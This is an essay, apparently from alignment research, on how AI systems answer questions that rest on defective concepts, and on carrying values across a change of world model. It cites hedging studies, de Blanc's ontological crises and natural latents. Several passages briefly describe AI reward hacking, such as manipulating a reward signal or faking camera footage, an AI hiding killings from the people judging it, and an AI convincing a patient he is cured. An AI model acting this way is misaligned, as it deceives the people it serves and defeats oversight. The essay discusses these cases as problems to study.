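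The bare no-referent answer, "There is no miasma, so I can't say", would probably have changed nothing. Officials who didn't believe it would have gone ahead with the flushing. Officials who did believe it might have stopped, which would have protected the river but left the waste in the crowded rooms. They could not have worked out that the water was to blame, because their records gave them no reason to suspect it. As *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* explains, the statistics on cholera deaths covered what believers in miasma thought important, such as the height of the land. William Farr, who published them, added the source of the victims' water only in 1853. Because a defective concept had shaped the evidence that might have exposed it, the most useful part of any of these answers would have been advice to record which company supplied water to each house where somebody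 died.

They might have rejected that advice too. When the Board of Health considered Snow's explanation of the Broad Street outbreak, it wrote, "We see no reason to adopt this belief." *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* points out that the sanitary reformers had strong incentives to reject water as the cause, because they had led the building of the sewers that emptied into the Thames. The example assumes that a flag prevents half the wrong actions, which seems optimistic when heeding the flag means accepting that your own work is spreading the disease.

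### How much a hedge changes

Researchers have measured how people respond to hedges and warnings when an answer may be false or the AI is unsure of it. Their experiments don't test defective concepts, so they are only indirect evidence about how people respond to flagged and no-referent answers.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers adapted from the July 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, chosen so that half were wrong. Two of those groups saw a hedge at the start of half the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The models are long out of date, but people's reactions to hedges may have changed less.

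| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Correct where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |

The last group never saw the AI's answers, so its "agreement" with them was coincidence. Only the first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect on agreement and accuracy. On the questions the AI got wrong, these hedges reduced people's error rate from 67 to 52 per cent, preventing about 22 per cent of the errors. If a flag prevented only that share of errors, the limits in the constructed example would be 0.09 and 0.36 instead of 0.04 and 0.56.

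People with no AI did best of all. They got 26 per cent of the questions wrong, close to the 30 per cent that the example assumes for guesses. But on average they searched the internet for about 93 per cent of the questions, so their result is weaker evidence for no-referent answers than it seems. Searching works for a medical fact that somebody has published, but a Victorian official who turned from the AI to the library would have found many books that blamed disease on miasma.

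Hedges can also lead people to reject right answers. Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within the impersonal group. With hedging, participants' accuracy rose from 32.8 to 48.0 per cent on questions the AI had got wrong, but fell from 94.8 to 83.1 per cent on those it had got right. Given these effects, hedging at random improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 43 per cent of the time. The comparison was exploratory, and the hedged groups as a whole did no worse than the unhedged group on questions the AI had got right, but it is still a reason to hedge only where needed.

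The exact wording makes a great difference. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96 per cent with "I am certain it's". The hedge in the medical experiment may have had a much smaller effect because it was followed by the same confident paragraph, with links, that everyone else saw. A flag that opens with "yes" and puts the warning in its second sentence could have the same weakness.

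People may also mistake a flag for an admission of ignorance. Of the 186 people who saw hedges in the medical experiment, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer, for instance because it had found conflicting information. Only ten attributed the hedge to the difficulty of the question. In that experiment, people were right to suspect the AI. But an AI that tells the host "it depends what you mean by miasma" knows exactly what happened at his party. If he concludes that it doesn't, he may ask someone who will give him a plain "yes".

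### Knowing that an answer is doubtful

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied whether people can tell which of a model's answers to trust. Each of the 301 participants read a model's explanations for 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers scored both these estimates and the model's internal confidence by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer is rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the participants between 0.59 and 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5.

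The researchers then varied the explanations. Participants trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A useful flag makes an answer longer than a plain "yes", so some of the host's new confidence could come from the length of the reply.

When the researchers selected the cases in which the hedge matched the model's real confidence, people got better at judging which answers to distrust, but their own answers to the questions did not improve because they had nothing better to replace the model's with. In 82 per cent of cases, they gave the model's answer as their own. When they changed it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions.

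Hedges probably helped in the medical study and not in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues because only the medical participants could look things up. Those who saw first-person hedges searched the internet for 34 per cent of the hedged answers, against 23 per cent of the unhedged ones. Steyvers and colleagues told people to use their own knowledge and the model's response, on questions that few of them could answer alone. So a warning prevents errors only if the person has another source to consult. For a defective concept, the AI may be the only source, which is a strong argument for a flag that states what to do, like the advice to keep the infectious guest at home.

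### What people conclude from a missing warning

Putting warnings on some items also affects how people judge the rest. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 news headlines, half of them false. For some participants, half the false headlines had the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the labels slightly lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines, from 0.220 to 0.187, and slightly raised that of the unlabelled false headlines, from 0.220 to 0.229.

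A follow-up with 1,568 people used a more conspicuous label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red on three quarters of the false headlines, and asked people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without labels, they would consider sharing 29.8 per cent of the false headlines. With labels, they would consider sharing 16.1 per cent of the stamped false headlines and 36.2 per cent of the unstamped ones.

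Overall, the stamps still reduced sharing of false headlines, to about 21 per cent on average. If the two effects stayed the same size, the stamps would help only if they covered more than about 32 per cent of the false headlines. But the side effect would probably shrink as stamps became rarer, since people would have less reason to think that an unstamped headline had passed a check.

The participants' inference was reasonable, because only four of the 20 unstamped headlines each of them saw were false, compared with half of all the headlines. People who trust the unflagged answers of a reporter that catches most mismatches reason the same way.

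A reporter could miss quite a few without meaning to hide them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results on how well models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, using the same kind of score as Steyvers and colleagues. On realistic factual questions, most scores were between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that withheld its doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent would also discard more than half of its right answers.

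Suppose a reporter detects mismatches with a score of 0.80, and its suspicion scores follow two bell curves of the same width, one for answers with a mismatch that matters and one for the rest. If it flags a fifth of the answers without such a mismatch, it will catch about 64 per cent of those with one. With p = 0.1, about a quarter of all answers are then flagged, and nearly three in four of those flags are unnecessary. Of the unflagged answers, 4.8 per cent still have a mismatch that matters. That is above the 4 per cent threshold for flagging in the constructed example, so people would be mistaken to treat every unflagged answer as safe.

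Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. For a third group, they stamped three quarters of the true headlines "TRUE" to make it clear that nobody had checked the unstamped ones. This group was slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps at all. A reporter could likewise say, "I compared your concept with mine, and the difference doesn't affect this decision." It would have to say this only when it had made the comparison, and the extra sentence would take time to read.

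### Testing a defective concept directly

An experiment on defective concepts needs a concept that works for a while and then fails at a rate the researchers control. Suppose participants manage villages in a computer game. In the training rounds, every village near a marsh smells bad and has an infected well, and participants are taught that "vell" rises from marshes and makes people ill. In later rounds, some marsh villages have clean wells and some villages on dry ground have infected ones. Before each choice between draining the marsh and closing the well, participants ask an assistant with access to the game's rules whether there is vell in the village.

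Researchers would assign people at random to one of six groups:

- an approximate answer ("Yes")
- a flagged answer ("Yes, something here makes people ill, but it's in the well")
- an ordinary hedge ("I'm not sure, but yes")
- a bare no-referent answer ("There is no such thing as vell")
- a no-referent answer with the useful fact added ("There is no such thing as vell, but the well is infected")
- no assistant

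They could set p at 0.02, 0.3 and 0.7, one value in each range of the constructed example. The wrong decisions in each group would replace the invented numbers for r and g and show how many people a flag deters from the right action. Afterwards, each participant would say whether the assistant was unsure of the facts or objecting to the word. If people who got the flag answered like people who got the hedge, they would have mistaken a statement about the concept for a statement of doubt.

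If each person made one decision, the researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 50 to 40 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is about 2,300 people in all, less than half the number in the first headline study.

The game would still make the no-referent answer look easier to accept than it is. A player who learned about vell twenty minutes ago can drop it without embarrassment. Miasma was harder for the Board of Health to give up, because it had built sewers based on that theory. A companion study could recruit people who already use a doubtful concept, such as the unspecified "toxins" that juice fasts supposedly flush out, and let them spend a little real money after hearing one of the replies.

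## Carrying values across a change of world model

A player who learns that there is no vell still has the game's goal of keeping his villagers healthy. Someone whose goal contains the defective concept has a harder problem. A person who fasts to rid himself of toxins may learn that there are no such toxins, and then has to work out whether he wanted anything that does exist. An AI can face the same problem, called an ontological crisis, if people define its goals in terms of a world model that it later replaces. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example, because the person's aims may have depended on the belief he lost.

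De Blanc explains in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) that a change of world model can leave an agent's goal undefined, even a goal as ordinary as heating a room. Suppose programmers give an agent classical physics and a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible state of the world. The number depends on the room's temperature, which depends on how the atoms move. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The utility function assigns no numbers to the new model's states until somebody translates it.

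Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent, for example, tries to maximise a reward signal it receives as input. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal only stands in for the changes people want, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. In the SmartVault, an agent with this kind of goal would try to make the footage show a diamond.

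### A corridor with an extra place

His own method translates the utility function through a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. For each new state s, φ gives a probability φ(o | s) to each old state o. The new utility function is

U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o), summed over the old states o.

To find φ, he adds a second map, ψ, which goes from old states to new ones, and chooses the pair so that each model can simulate the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict what an action will do in the new model. It can translate its present state into the old model with φ, work out the result of the action there, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings. A computer search looks for the maps that make the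 total discrepancy as small as possible. (De Blanc measures it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.)

He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. Call them A, B, C and D, from left to right. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places, which we can number from 1 to 5. The search produced this map:

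| New place | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In his example, the agent's goal is to stand at the right end, so D has a utility of 1 and the other old places have 0. After translation, place 5 has a utility of 1 and the other new places have 0, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end.

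Suppose the goal was to stand in B, the second place. Place 2 gets a utility of 1, and place 3 gets 0.503 × 1 + 0.496 × 0 = 0.503. The fraction comes entirely from the translation, since the agent has no doubt about its position when it stands in place 3.

A reporter can use the same map to answer questions. If an operator who still believes in four places asks, "Are you in the second place?", the translated probability of "yes" is 1 when the agent is in place 2 and 0.503 when it is in place 3. These numbers equal the utilities, as they always will when the goal is for the answer to be "yes". So an AI that chooses plans by their approximate answers is also pursuing a translated goal, although nobody has told the operator that his goal needed translating.

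A reporter that has to give the more probable answer answers "yes" from place 3, by a margin of 0.007. But the corridor is symmetrical, so the mirror image of this map fits the two models equally well. The mirrored map swaps the two fractions, which changes the answer to "no". De Blanc also reports that his search found several local optima, which are maps that no small change would improve, and he published the best result of ten runs. The agent's goal could therefore depend on where the search started. According to LessWrong, some changes of this kind could go undetected until they cause harm, and a change from 0.503 to 0.496 would be easy to miss.

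Even the best map predicts badly around the middle of the corridor. In the new model, an agent that steps left from place 3 certainly arrives at place 2. Predicting the same step through the old model gives place 2 a probability of only about 0.35 and the left end 0.51. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the old model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the two ends, but place 3 comes back as place 3 only 28 per cent of the time.

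The main problem is that the map doesn't take account of why anyone wanted the agent in B, and a better search wouldn't solve that. B was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, and no place in the longer corridor is both. Suppose the programmers chose B because a charging cable from the right end reaches exactly that far. Then the agent should stand in place 3, because the cable won't reach place 2. If they chose B so that the agent could reach a shelf one step to its left, it should stand in place 2, because the shelf is out of reach from place 3. The two models are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the models must give the same answer in both. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says people should also study how humans reinterpret their own values.

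### Rescuing a value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, has proposed that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value that other thing just as much. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* compares this rule to the principle that a new scientific theory must still account for the old observations.

His example is an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake, whether or not anyone feels it. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The species doesn't find even fast-moving particles lovely. Some members despair because they think science has shown that heat doesn't exist and that their sense of it was an illusion. Others conclude that heat was made of moving particles all along, so the warm water they loved is still warm. They decide to imagine warmth whenever they think of fast particles,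 which attaches the old feeling to the new model.

Arbital treats "there is really no such thing as heat" as mainly a value judgement. The despairing and the contented members agree about every particle. When the despairing members say there is no heat, they are in effect saying that nobody should care about warmth unless it is a basic ingredient of the universe.

This is a serious objection to giving a no-referent answer about something a person values, because the person may take the answer as a reason to stop caring about it. But the objection's force depends on how much of the concept's role is filled. "There is no heat" is also false as physics, but "there is no phlogiston" is true, and someone who loved phlogiston would have to accept it. In a partial elimination, an AI that says only "there is no such thing" reports that part of the role is empty, but also suggests that whatever fills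 the rest isn't worth wanting.

A person in a crisis can drop the old value or rebind it to the new model. Either choice is consistent, because neither someone who has completely stopped valuing warmth nor someone who now values moving particles wants to switch. Yudkowsky appeals to the undecided person's sense that it would be silly to end up valuing nothing just because the universe isn't built the way he imagined. This argument is persuasive when everything he cares about is at stake, but weaker when only one of his many values is, since a man who stops caring about toxins, for example, may be better off.

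A value can also split when one concept turns out to cover two things. Suppose the species had prized the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, then learned that peppers burn the tongue because of a chemical, even when they are cold. Yudkowsky allows that both things might inherit the value, or that the discovery might change how people feel about one of them. Values are more flexible than questions in this respect, because a person can value both peppers and fires, while someone who asks for a body's mass when "mass" has two candidate referents may have to choose one to get a single answer.

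If a value grew out of a false theory, the closest match in the new model may be the wrong thing to value. Suppose someone believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and decided that the fluid was what made warmth good. On learning that caloric doesn't exist, he could start to value the most similar thing, which might be electricity. Arbital suggests that he instead go back to what he felt about warmth before he had the theory. The same advice would have helped the officials in London who wanted streets free of miasma. The closest match to miasma was arguably the smell. But they wanted miasma gone so that people would stay well, and for cholera that required clean drinking water, which is very different from clean air.

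It isn't clear how far back to go. Many people came to believe in equal rights partly because they believed God created all souls equal. If they discarded every moral belief with a doubtful origin, they might lose one of their best. Yudkowsky leaves this open but offers a useful test, which is to ask what one would have come to value if one had always known the truth. If the programmers with the cable had always known about the fifth place, they would have chosen place 3.

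### Ghosts

Some values have no obvious counterpart in a new world model, as Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem*. He begins with the fact that people care about things they will never observe. For example, someone might pay to have her name etched on a plaque and sent out of the solar system. She would want the engraver to include her name even though she would never find out if it were missing. So she values the engraving itself, not her belief about it. In her model the engraving is a latent variable, one she infers or assumes instead of observing directly.

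An AI that learned people's values only from their judgements could get those values wrong. If it showed people pictures of possible worlds and learned from their rankings, it might conclude that they object to mass graves only when the graves appear in the news. It would then have a reason to keep killings secret. To avoid this mistake, it has to find out what the latent variables in people's world models correspond to in the world.

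Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist. Wentworth says that asking whether such a value is "actually satisfied" is a "type error", like asking a computer program to multiply a word by three. An AI could use her world model, but it would make bad predictions, and a better model has no variable for the ghosts. He expects many other concepts to carry over to better models. Any intelligent observer could notice that examining one tree gives information about others, so "tree" probably corresponds to something in most good models.

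The ghosts may not matter much if she values plenty of other things. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, considers a harder case, in which nearly all of someone's morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of her ancestors. That is why she is honest, works hard and doesn't kill her relatives. When she learns that there are no ghosts, she could give up these duties, keep them anyway, keep them in honour of her ancestors' memory, or keep most of them and revise the ones that her belief had distorted. Comparing her old model with a better one won't show which of these she should do.

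Demski argues that the AI should follow the ways of revising concepts that people themselves endorse. This differs from predicting how someone will react to a better model, because she may expect to react badly and want help thinking it through. She also doesn't have to understand the better model. A patient who thinks of depression as a single thing can recognise that an excellent psychiatrist judges it better than he does, even if the psychiatrist thinks of it as several problems that reinforce each other. He can likewise come to trust an AI's model to track what he cares about. The AI's estimates have to track how depressed he actually is, in his sense of the word, rather than how depressed he believes he is. Otherwise the AI could succeed by convincing him that he was cured.

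Wentworth is more hopeful that a general method could match up most concepts and return an error for the rest. The two proposals fit together well, since someone still has to decide what to do about the errors. Demski's proposal seems to me the right way to handle them, although people who endorse different ways of revising their concepts would get different results. His proposal also affects reporting, because people can endorse a revision only if they know there is something to revise, and they can't learn that from an approximate answer.

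### Concepts that survive translation

Some concepts carry over without anyone having to choose. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when this is guaranteed. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. Assume also that each latent satisfies mediation, meaning that it accounts for the whole connection between the observations. Once Alice knows Λᴬ, she can learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁, and the same holds for Bob and Λᴮ.

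Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers also meets redundancy, which means that she could work out the value of Λᴬ from either X₁ or X₂ alone. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

If each observation alone determines Alice's latent Λᴬ, then Λᴬ is part of the information that the two observations share. All of that information passes through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because it trivially accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determines it, and the same argument applies to X₂.

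Temperature is a good example. In a gas at equilibrium, either of two well-separated portions gives almost exactly the same temperature. Once the temperature is known, knowing the molecules in one portion adds almost no information about the molecules in the other. So if an AI's latent explains the connection between the two portions, some function of that latent gives the temperature. That function is a direct translator for this one concept. Anything a person values about the temperature can pass through it without loss, though the theorem doesn't show that training would find it.

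The result still holds when the conditions are only nearly met. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always gives the same result as the first. On average it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with 1 bit for one flip of a fair coin. The theorem guarantees that any latent that fully explains the connection between the batches determines Carol's first result to within about 0.12 bits. This average error is small, but nearly all of it comes from coins that are almost fair. An AI that searches through many plans could choose one that depends on such a coin.

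The guarantee applies only when natural latents exist, which they don't always, and when Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two observations. The two corridor models don't meet the second condition, because the old one predicts that three steps will take the agent from the left end to the right end, and the new one predicts four. The host and the AI agree that people who share a room tend to fall ill together, but only the host expects incense to help, so the theorem could cover at most the part of "miasma" on which they agree.

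The examples are also simpler than most of what people value. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for returning to gases, dogs and trees and rarely dealing with friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes monogamy and consciousness as test cases. One reader doubted that even "chair" would pass, since chairs vary so much in shape and material that what they share may be that one person can sit on them. Condensation, a related theory, is also meant to show that agents who agree about a few things, such as the readings of scientific instruments, will share more abstract concepts, according to *Condensation and Relevance*. Neither theory has yet shown that concepts like friendship carry over.

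### An agent that never gives up its ontology

De Blanc's agent switches from one model to another, but it isn't obvious that an ideal agent ever would. Suppose programmers state its utility function in the same terms as its prior, which is the set of hypotheses it starts with and the probability it gives to each. Learning only moves probability from some hypotheses to others. If the prior is rich enough, the agent will find some way to describe quantum physics in its original terms, and if not, it will become more and more confused. Its utility function applies either way, so the agent has no crisis, but the programmers may have a problem because the function may no longer favour what they had in mind.

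A review published below *The Pointers Problem* develops this idea into a design. The agent's rewards are defined in one fixed model, which deliberately leaves some of the rules of the world open. Each hypothesis comes with an interpretation, ι, which maps every state of the hypothesis to a state of the fixed model. The utility of a state s is r(ι(s)), where r is the reward in the fixed model. This closely resembles de Blanc's formula, but the agent has its interpretations from the start and doesn't have to construct one after a discovery.

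This can still leave the value of place 3 in the corridor dependent on the prior. Suppose the fixed model has places A to D but leaves open whether a step always leads out of B or C. The five-place corridor then fits in two ways, because place 3 can count as part of B or as part of C. Both hypotheses predict the same sights after the same steps, so no experience can favour one over the other. If only these two fit, and the prior gives the first a share w of their combined probability, an agent whose goal is B will always value place 3 at w. The person who wrote the prior will have decided how much place 3 is worth to the agent, probably without imagining a fifth place. The review's list of open problems includes hypotheses that no observation can tell apart.

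### Leaving the question to later selves

Christiano and colleagues would leave questions like this one to people's future selves, and their appendices describe how. Narrow elicitation can't tell a person how good the distant consequences of an action are, but it can answer ordinary questions about what would happen to him in the next day. Suppose the AI could lock his door tonight or leave it unlocked. He asks about the man he would be tomorrow in each case, and finds that one of them has eaten and the other has missed a meal. From all the people he might become, he picks the one he would most like to make decisions for him. (He could also pick somebody else, if he thought that person wiser.)

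The person he picks then chooses a successor in the same way, and so on for a long time. None of this has to happen before the AI acts, because the AI predicts the choices. It takes the action it expects the last person in the chain to like best. To do this, it mainly has to keep people safe and hold on to resources they can use later for whatever they decide is good, so it doesn't have to know in detail what the last person will want. By then people may understand ghosts, germs or the length of the corridor much better, and they can decide for themselves what their old values apply to.

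Small mistakes could add up. If each daily handover had a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving what mattered, the chance of preserving it for a year would be 69 per cent, and for ten years under 3 per cent. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already take this risk, since the choices they make today affect who they will be tomorrow. That is fair as long as the successors are ordinary, but an AI can search through far more possible successors than anyone could become by accident, and some of them might be appealing for bad reasons. To guard against one form of this, the proposal has someone outside each possible future judge it, so the AI gains nothing by making that future's inhabitants easy to please.

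Waiting can also do harm, so the officials in London couldn't leave the sewage where it was until somebody understood cholera. And people can put off a decision about something only if it still exists when they come to decide. If the owner of the jadeite wants to wait until chemists know more about jade, the AI must not convert it to nephrite in the meantime. So the AI has to notice which actions would prevent a later choice, and tell people about the mismatch before it takes any of those actions.

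### Who decides what the old value applies to

Suppose the agent is in place 3 when the operator asks whether it is in the second place. If the reporter says "yes", the people who chose the rule for scoring maps have decided for him that place 3 counts as the second place, though the random numbers that started the search also affected the result. Those people may never have thought about his cable. He believes that the agent is where he wanted it, so he has no reason to correct them.

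The reporter could give a flagged answer instead: "Roughly, but there are five places, not four. I'm in the middle one, two steps from either end." This leaves the decision to the operator. If the cable reaches, he can leave the agent where it is. If he was thinking of the shelf, he can tell it to move one step left. The AI still has some influence, because it chose to mention the distances rather than, say, the draught from a nearby door.

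A no-referent answer would be, "There is no second place in the sense you mean, because no place here is one step from the left end and two from the right." This leaves the decision to the operator, if he is there to make it. But a planning program may be using the answers to score thousands of plans, and then its programmers must have specified how to score a no-referent answer. If they set the score to zero for every plan, the AI has in effect dropped the goal and will sacrifice whatever the operator wanted for the slightest gain elsewhere. It would be safer for the program to stop and ask the operator.

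The choice of reply matters much more to the woman who asks whether her ancestors' ghosts are content. Suppose the AI treats her question as asking whether her family still keeps its customs, because that is the closest match in its world model, and answers "yes". It has then decided what her devotion was about without her knowing there was a choice. Answering "There are no ghosts" would leave that choice to her, but she might conclude that there was nothing left to decide. The AI could add that her family still tells her grandmother's stories and tends the graves, and ask whether that is part of what she hoped for. She may say that it isn't, and that she needs time to think.
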